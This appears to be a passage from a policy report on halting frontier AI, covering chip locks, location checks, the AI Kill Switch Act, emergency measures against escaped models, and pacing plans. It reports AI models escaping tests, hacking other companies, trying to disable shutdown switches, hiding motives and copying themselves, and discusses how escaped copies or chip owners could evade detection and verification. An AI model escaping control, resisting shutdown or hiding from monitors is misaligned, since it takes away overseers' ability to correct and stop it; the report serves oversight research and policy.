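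The most ambitious idea is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count the operations used to produce each piece of a model and attach the count to that piece as a digital receipt. Adding up the receipts would give the size of the whole training run, and the supervisors could stop it at an agreed limit without interrupting other work, which a simple licence cannot do. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect flexHEGs to be most useful between countries, because they could prove claims about what a chip has done and will do. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect flexHEGs to need several years of research.

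### Checking where a chip is

A regulator can test a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

The division by two is there because the message goes out and back. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds. Then the chip is at most

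300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km

away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light needs more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip cannot be there. In practice it is probably within 400 km, because light in optical fibre travels about a third slower.

A slow answer proves much less. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in Hong Kong, or in Malaysia on a poor connection. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds another 150 km to the limit. A regulator can narrow the area by combining the delays to several servers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. But the result is usually accurate only to country level unless a server is very close to the chip, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

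Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a chipmaker. They also describe ways to cheat. An owner can send the reply by a roundabout route to hide where the chip is, or over an unusually fast private line to make it look closer than it is. No line can carry the reply faster than light, but a fast one can fool a regulator who estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Someone who hacks the server can fake the measurement, and someone who extracts the chip's signing key could answer from a permitted country on behalf of a chip in a forbidden one. Officials also learn nothing from the check while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

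Location checks become part of an off switch when a regulator refuses to renew the licence of any chip that fails one. On their own, they do not stop a chip from running.

### Two plans for a halt

In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes two limits on computation. The total used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the first limit was above anything yet trained. The total includes the computation behind any larger model used to train a smaller one, so a developer could not reset the count by copying a big model's abilities into a new one.

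The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* describe how enforcement through chips might start. The US government would ask every company that operates in the country or uses American-made chips to stop training runs that might exceed the proposed compute limit, and would say that it may lift the pause if other countries don't follow. Within about a year, companies would have to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster faster than 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The United States and China would then negotiate a treaty and set up an international agency, which would receive usage reports directly from the hardware and could lower or raise the limits.

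By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Aguirre would also accept requiring several governors to sign, so that countries can share control.

Liability is meant to work sooner than regulation. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Everyone responsible for such a system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. Courts could also order a company to stop a dangerous training run. Such an order needs no special chips, but it would bind only companies within the court's jurisdiction, and a judge would have to issue it before the run finished.

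*Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, focuses on how to enforce a limit and leaves the limit itself to whichever body runs the scheme. A national regulator or treaty organisation would set computing quotas and issue the licences. It could also use *model locking*, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and nobody can run the model elsewhere until the oversight body releases the decryption key. The developer could still misuse the model internally.

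| | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10²⁷ FLOP in total; 10²⁰ operations per second | Set and revised by the governing body |
| Who permits computing | Chip seller by default, or several governors together | National regulator or treaty body |
| Chipmakers | Build in metering, location checks and remote permission | Build in limits; register factories and report output and sales; keep to production quotas |
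| Cloud firms | Report computing used; obtain permission for large clusters | Check customers' identities and projects; log use; refuse unverified customers |
| States | Impose the caps and liability; agree a treaty; restrict exports to outsiders | License chip production and exports; inspect factories and data centres; punish violations |

Aguirre's plan is easier to test because it includes specific numbers, but they would soon become outdated. One study he cites found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI improved at the same rate for five years, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about a hundredth of that. The agency could keep lowering the cap, but Aguirre admits that as chips also get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps single processors.

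A common answer to people who fear surveillance is good for now, but each reduction of the cap would weaken it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs $40,000, so no phone or laptop contains one, and that hundreds of weaker chips wired together are a very poor substitute.

A developer could evade the quota described by Al Ramiah and colleagues by splitting one large run into many small ones that each stay within it. They consider limiting the connections between chips, for example by making data centres use slow cables, but cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. They conclude that such limits are useful only if total computing is also counted.

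### The chips already sold

Any chip sold without these features is a gap in both plans. Firmware licensing is the quickest remedy, since owners can install it on chips they already have. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, that a sturdier version would take six, and that the first chips could use it within a year. Governments could order owners to update. If they don't, chipmakers could require the update for warranty coverage, and export officials could require it of anyone buying more chips. A cloud company that wants next year's chips would probably comply, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware.

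Better-protected hardware would take much longer to spread. If development took between 18 months and four years, and widespread deployment took another four years, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Growth in computing would help somewhat by shrinking the share that comes from chips without locks. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had locks, chips without them would provide half of the total after one year and a sixteenth after four, even if none were thrown away. But those older chips could still train everything they can train now, and better methods would let them train more. Their owners might also be the very people a halt would need to reach.

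CNAS proposes introducing the features in stages. Chipmakers would first put a basic licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, then make later chips tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof. To avoid spending public money on the work, the US government would promise chipmakers easier access to export markets in return for specific security features. This gives Nvidia a reason to take part, though a government seeking a halt might not want to reward chipmakers with more sales abroad.

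### Chips from outside, and states that tamper

A lock on American chips has no effect on chips that a Chinese company designs and makes at home. CNAS argues that the few allied countries that control the supply chain for the most advanced chips could agree to put the mechanisms in all such chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose tracking the machines and materials that chip factories need. These measures could keep outsiders behind for some time, but they cannot stop China from making its own chips, so Aguirre's plan depends on China joining.

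The locks could also push buyers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and stop buying American technology. They would have some reason for distrust, since a foreign power would control their computing through the licences, and anyone who destroyed all the signing keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and making each licence last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre.

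If rivals agreed to use the same locks, each would need to know that the other had not built in a secret way around them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed and finds that none is sufficient alone. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to photograph the circuits.

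A state can also attack chips it has bought, with expert staff and perhaps with secret knowledge of flaws in the cryptography. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against such attackers as an open problem. The strongest counterargument is that a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips, so breaking one in a laboratory gains a state very little, and Petrie's design would force it to defeat thousands of blocks on each chip. Inspectors might notice work on that scale. If the state expelled them, the other parties could stop signing licences, and its chips would lose permission to run within days unless it had already broken the locks.

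### Controls at the data centre

A government can halt computing on its own territory without a lock in the chip, by sending officials to the data centre to have the chips switched off. Petrie calls direct physical control the most straightforward method and wants chip-level switches for places with little oversight. Inspections also work on old chips, so they are the most practical way to deal with those already sold.

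Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection would work for exported chips. The company supplies an inventory and a floor plan in advance. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records and photograph what they find. Between visits, inspectors could use fixed cameras or ask staff to carry a camera to a specific rack, though they would have to guard against AI-generated video.

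A more unusual proposal would require an owner to deliver specific, randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to get them back in time. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing.

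In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to send chips to China. To deceive inspectors, the men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials and make sure the machines run. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its own key, so features inside the chip also make inspections more reliable.

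Inspectors also can't visit sites they don't know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. They want location checks to run continuously, with video and physical visits when something looks wrong. Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to chip sellers and independent auditors, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology.

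### What Congress and Nvidia had done by late 2026

The Chip Security Act is the measure that has advanced furthest in Congress. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of its sponsors, Democrat Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up.

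The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 is about tracking chips. Under its central clause, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Secretary of Commerce has a year after the law takes effect to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted the chips illegally. It could check a chip's location by measuring signal delay, but the department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead. Rehman objects that periodic visits give owners time to hide the evidence, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

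The bill would do little to help enforce a halt. It covers chips sent abroad but not those in American data centres, and it avoids remote shutdown. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the draft from another Washington think tank, found that it did not mandate kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and deferred more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence authorisation act.

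The chip industry has resisted even the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to the magazine. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop". Engineers have also built working prototypes on H100s.

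Nvidia has also begun to build the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on how long signals take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install the software, so it will not catch smugglers. Neither the software nor the bill lets a regulator stop a chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and have the licence checked before the chip could connect.

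## What would a government need to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency?

To stop one dangerous AI system, a government needs to know where the system is running, have legal power over whoever runs it, and act before the system spreads. It does not need a lock on every chip. If a cooperative American company runs the system on its own servers, the US government can already get it switched off, but only by using laws written for other purposes.

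In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users. The piece summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at the legal website Lawfare, who argues that the government has great power over frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that no coherent body of law governs when it should use that power or by what standard.

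### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, the power to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.

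The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The $100 million threshold is fairly high. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40 percent of the chip's rated speed, that comes to

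5 × 10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or seven times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which many proposals call for closer scrutiny. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold rises, although better training methods are a reason to lower it. DHS could correct this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions every year.

DHS would have to write rules that require each company to be able to do four things:

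- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself only requires DHS to consider milder responses when it writes the rules, such as throttling, disabling a single capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. DHS must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

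The bill does not require companies to practise a shutdown. DHS could add drills to its rules, and it would have good reason to, because otherwise the switch might not be fully tested before an emergency.

### How an emergency order would work

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
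- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, or during other structured testing.

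After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic checks, and report to Congress.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| DHS writes the shutdown rules | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| DHS publishes voluntary shutdown standards | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
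| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks DHS to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers | 5 days; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Order ends | No limit given |

A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so even the higher fine would be less than half of that. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue. A court order would probably worry a company more than the fine, since executives could be held in contempt for ignoring it.

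At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The poll suggests the idea is popular, but it did not compare support for different versions of the law.

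In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, 2024). In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he revived the idea in an order to state agencies, which Kuang describes as a return to parts of the bill he had rejected (*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Days later, his office named experts to help with the work, including the creation of a kill switch (*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The order is weaker than SB 1047 would have been because it tells state agencies to prepare rules and does not itself place a duty on developers.

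### Who decides, what stops, and when?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers some of these questions well.

The proposal gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. This allows a fast decision but concentrates power, because the same secretary finds that an incident has occurred, hears the first appeal and sets the fine. The order stays in force during that appeal. The proposal sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a secretary could keep a system off long after the danger had passed, unless a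 court intervened.

The bill is more flexible about what to stop. The action must be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could suspend one account and leave millions of other customers alone. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. But a company may not be able to isolate the fault quickly, and hospitals, banks and utilities may depend on the same model. If these services have no backup, officials will hesitate to use the switch even when they should.

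The bill is weakest on timing. The secretary may act only after an incident has occurred, even if there is already evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe. Yet an incident need not involve harm. Read literally, the definition would cover a software agent that pursued a trivial goal its developer never intended. The requirement that action be proportionate should prevent a shutdown in such a case, but companies would still have to guess which odd behaviour to report.

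Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem that led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models, but the bill's text supports neither claim very well. Commerce acted because the models were so good at hacking, and a dangerous capability is not a covered incident unless the model hides it or uses it in a way the bill lists.

The breach began during one of OpenAI's own tests, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes testing. It also reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Both points can be disputed. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could say the test ended when the models got out. Its definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing, not whether the system has been released. But DHS should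 not have to settle these disputes during an emergency.

Within two weeks, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report posted on Lieu's website. Some exemption for testing makes sense, since developers would test less if every failure they provoked could lead to a shutdown order. The exemption would work better if it clearly ended once a system reached a computer outside the test.

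### One data centre or thousands of computers

In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. The operator knows which machines are running it and can stop the program, disconnect the network or cut the power. A physical power cutoff helps because a model that has taken over the operator's software cannot block it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to disable a switch, hide their motives and copy themselves elsewhere.

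Copying changes the problem because it can happen so quickly. A 200-gigabyte model is 1,600 gigabits, so over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second it could leave the building in

1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds.

The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, starting only when the company learns of it. In July, OpenAI took days to learn of an incident.

Once there are many copies, a search that misses very few of them can still fail. Suppose investigators have a 99 percent chance of finding and stopping any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all of them is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of copies:

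| Copies | Chance of stopping every one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

With 1,000 copies, about ten would survive, and each could start copying again. Real searches would probably do worse, since the copies might hide or move during the search.

A frontier model is too large to fit on an ordinary laptop, which offers some protection if a copy escapes. The copy would have to rent or break into a powerful server, or split itself across many weaker machines and run much more slowly. A smaller model could run on more machines, so it would be harder to find.

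The law is also harder to apply to an escaped copy, because an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act binds the company responsible for the system, while the copy runs on someone else's computers. Feldgoise and colleagues write that the organisation able to stop a system may be neither its developer nor its owner. For example, a cloud provider can switch off a server, and a network operator can block an internet address. They think stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once and much more coordination. DHS would therefore need to know in advance whom to call at each of these companies, and would need separate legal authority over those the bill doesn't cover.

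### MIRI's emergency measures

Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of measures for these harder cases. They offer the list as a starting point for research, and some of the measures may not work.

The government first has to locate the system. Investigators might trace an internet address to a machine, or recognise the system's writing with AI-text detectors or watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output. Tracing works best when the system has reached only a few data centres. A copy that routes its traffic through other people's computers would be much harder to trace, and one that controls its own software might stop adding the watermark. The paper concedes that finding a rogue system could be effectively impossible.

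While working to shut down an escaped AI system, the authorities would also try to limit its spread. The system would need computing power, and probably money to pay for it. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work websites could therefore check that each customer is a real, identified person. Security teams could find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before an AI exploits them. Governments could also run publicity campaigns asking people not to help rogue AI systems.

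These are the most promising measures on the list, since most of them also protect against ordinary fraud and hacking, and governments could start on them now. Their main drawback is the loss of privacy, because everyone would have to prove their identity to keep a few machines out. They also fail if a person with a genuine account agrees to help the AI system.

If the system has already spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest studying three last resorts: cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons that reach very large numbers of computers. They do not know whether any of these would be technically feasible.

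A blackout would do little to stop an AI in a well-equipped data centre, because many have backup generators that would keep it running while nearby homes lost power. A blackout would work better against copies on home computers, but those might restart when the power returned unless someone had removed them first. An electromagnetic pulse could do lasting damage to equipment that hospitals, water companies and the emergency services rely on, and to whatever the authorities were using to track the AI. A country also could not safely use a pulse or a cyberattack against copies in another country, which might treat it as an act of war.

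A government would therefore have to be very confident both that the AI would do more harm than the remedy and that the remedy would reach nearly every copy. Early in an emergency, it probably wouldn't know either. This is a strong argument for spending money on containment and detection while the system is still in one place.

The fourth measure is to protect the systems an AI might damage. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains can fail in a cascade, where one breakdown causes the next. Barnett and colleagues want fail-safes that interrupt the cascade, much as stock exchanges already suspend trading after a steep fall. These would reduce the harm even if nobody could find the AI, though they would not stop it. They would also help when a storm or an ordinary software fault starts the cascade.

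### Why stopping one system is not a halt

An emergency order would apply only to the company where the incident happened. If DHS shut down a model at company A, companies B and C could keep training stronger ones, and the secretary would need to find a separate incident at each to stop them. Company A might also be able to keep training its next model, because the powers listed in the bill cover systems in use. Lieu told CNBC, in the report on his office's website, that the bill does not slow how companies build their models. Chip operating licences, by contrast, could stop training as well as use.

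The bill would not cover some developers. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model, use it only for its own research and earn nothing from customers. It would then fall below the revenue threshold, even though the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worry most about AI systems that do AI research.

Lieu also acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. He has not ruled out including them later in what he called the alert system. Extending the shutdown duty to them would achieve little, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

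A government also has limited power over AI systems in other countries. DHS could order an American company to stop, but it could not inspect a data centre in China without Chinese consent. Smaller AI powers have even less reach. When the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quoted the objection that a country with its own switch would remain at the mercy of systems built in the United States.

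The bill would still help with halt readiness. It would give one agency the legal authority to order shutdowns and some practice in doing so, and it would make the largest companies build the means to carry out those orders. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments may not take a halt seriously until there has been an emergency, and an agency that had handled one would be better placed to help organise a halt. But Congress would have to give the agency new powers over training, and over companies that had not had an incident.

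Some of the bill's supporters do not want to go that far. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' press release that reliable brakes will let American AI accelerate, because customers will trust it with more important work. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supports the bill. Its US director, Connor Leahy, calls it "a great step in the right direction" but says more work is needed to address the risk of human extinction.

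## What could the United States prepare before deciding to slow AI development?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government stop one company's system after an incident. Three American plans from 2026 describe how the government could slow all the frontier companies, preferably before a serious incident. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), published on August 5, eight days after *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes four rules the government could impose. On August 6, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations for preparing for a slowdown without yet starting one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then wrote two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. The second proposes five principles for a federal law.

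### Measures worth taking either way

IFP is the most doubtful of the three about the danger. It examined the claims behind the employees' letter and found decent evidence that AI companies are getting closer to automating their own research. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. But in August 2026 the research group Epoch AI still saw no speed-up in general AI capabilities on its tests. IFP found mostly qualitative arguments for the claims that automated research would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, but it could not rule them out.

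It therefore looked for measures that the government would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. Each has to meet five criteria:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a problem;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
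- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Fixing security flaws in widely used software is easy to justify, since it also protects hospitals and banks from human hackers. A ban on new data centres is not justified, because it would hold back useful AI along with dangerous research. IFP fears that an alarmed public will push politicians into such a ban if nobody has prepared a better option.

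Some of IFP's own recommendations fit the criteria less well. In two of them, IFP asks Congress to speed up construction of power supplies and data centres to keep the United States ahead of China. That lead would make a slowdown less risky, but the data centres would also give American companies more chips for automated research, which would make a slowdown more necessary.

### If a threshold is passed, move resources

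IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes its own version. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand it.

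In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large jump in hacking ability.

IFP worries that jumps of that size could someday come every week or every day. Its thresholds might prevent that but still let capabilities grow much faster than they do today.

IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. With advice from companies and outside experts, CAISI would write guidelines on how much risk is unacceptable, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how a company could shift its computing without going out of business. Companies would not have to commit to following them. IFP thinks most of the value would come from government and industry planning together for what to do after a sudden jump in capabilities.

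CAISI would need to be much bigger to do this. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the AI companies. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and the power to pay companies for safety work, for example by subsidising computing for their alignment teams.

IFP calls the sum a minimum, and it is small next to the companies' spending. Anthropic, for example, spent more than that on computing every two days in the first half of 2026. The sum could pay for expertise, but it could not shift much computing away from capabilities research. A company that crosses a threshold is also likely to have the most to gain from continuing. Encouragement would probably have to come from a law or a very large contract, and IFP specifies neither.

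### A consortium for verification

IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a limit within the United States today, but it is not enough between countries. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and IFP warns that pacing could then become "a euphemism for pausing". Better verification would allow agreements that restrict only dangerous work, but by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology.

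IFP's main remedy is an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry, with help from philanthropists. It would decide what future agreements need to verify and by when, then fund teams to build the tools. IFP lists four families of them:

- meters attached to a data centre that infer the type of work from signals such as power use;
- secure features inside the chips;
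- spot checks that run a small sample of the work again and compare the results;
- AI inspectors that read a company's secrets, report only whether it broke the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

Researchers struggle to get hardware to practise on. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. AIVEC would ask AI and cloud companies to donate equipment for shared test sites.

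It would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, and uses it for real AI work under a mock agreement with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke the agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another had broken it. This is a sensible way to test such tools, since a treaty needs methods that work even when owners try to cheat.

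The last step is a fully verifiable data centre. Meters, chips and spot checks that work in a laboratory may still fail, or cost too much, when engineers combine them in a building that runs frontier models. AIVEC would coordinate a series of pilot sites, and intelligence agencies would try to evade the controls. IFP gives no price for this. The closest comparison it cites is an estimate by the research organisation RAND for a different facility, which would protect model weights from theft by foreign states. RAND put the cost at $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version.

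Even a perfect data centre of this kind would not reveal chips hidden elsewhere, so IFP asks American intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing abroad using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

This programme may take too long. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that AI research may speed up so much in 2027 that avoiding a catastrophe could require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. New research programmes and a series of pilot data centres would be hard to finish by then, though CAISI's guidelines and the first test sites might be ready.

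### Four rules the government could impose

The AI Futures Project starts from rules that could work soon. It suggests trying its four options roughly in order, from simplest to most demanding, but choosing only one of the second and third.

| Option | Rule | How the government would enforce it | What preparation improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | Check that all computing serves outside customers or stands idle | Lets the government move sooner to a rule that permits some training |
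| Minimum shares | 70% of computing for outside customers, 25% for open safety research | Auditors inside the company | Settles what companies must publish and how auditors measure capabilities |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Auditors judge which AI activity counts as AI research | Gives auditors practice in drawing that line |
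| Risk ceiling | A company's estimated risk must stay below a monthly limit | Several independent assessors inside the company | Creates competent assessors whom companies cannot easily pressure |

The pause is a temporary measure under which every chip must be either used to serve customers or left idle. A company could not train a frontier model under this rule, and an auditor would not have to argue about what counts as research. Some progress would continue, because engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company that saw the rule coming could generate training data in advance.

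A company could try to get around the minimum shares by disguising research as customer service. For example, it might sell computing power to a friendly firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

With the open safety share, auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would have them check only that the company publishes its code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then fund all of the work itself and give the benefit to its competitors. However, a company that had to publish everything might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, and so learn little about its best models. The share would therefore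 start at around 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the exceptions worked.

A company that obeyed both minimums would have 5 percent of its computing left for capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would spill over into capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, which makes 10 in all. Suppose the company had started at 66 percent, as in Larsen and Dean's example. By Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, the rate of software progress would be

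(10 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.43

of what it was before. That is a real slowdown, but a long way from a halt. As with Larsen and Dean's cap, the true effect would probably be larger.

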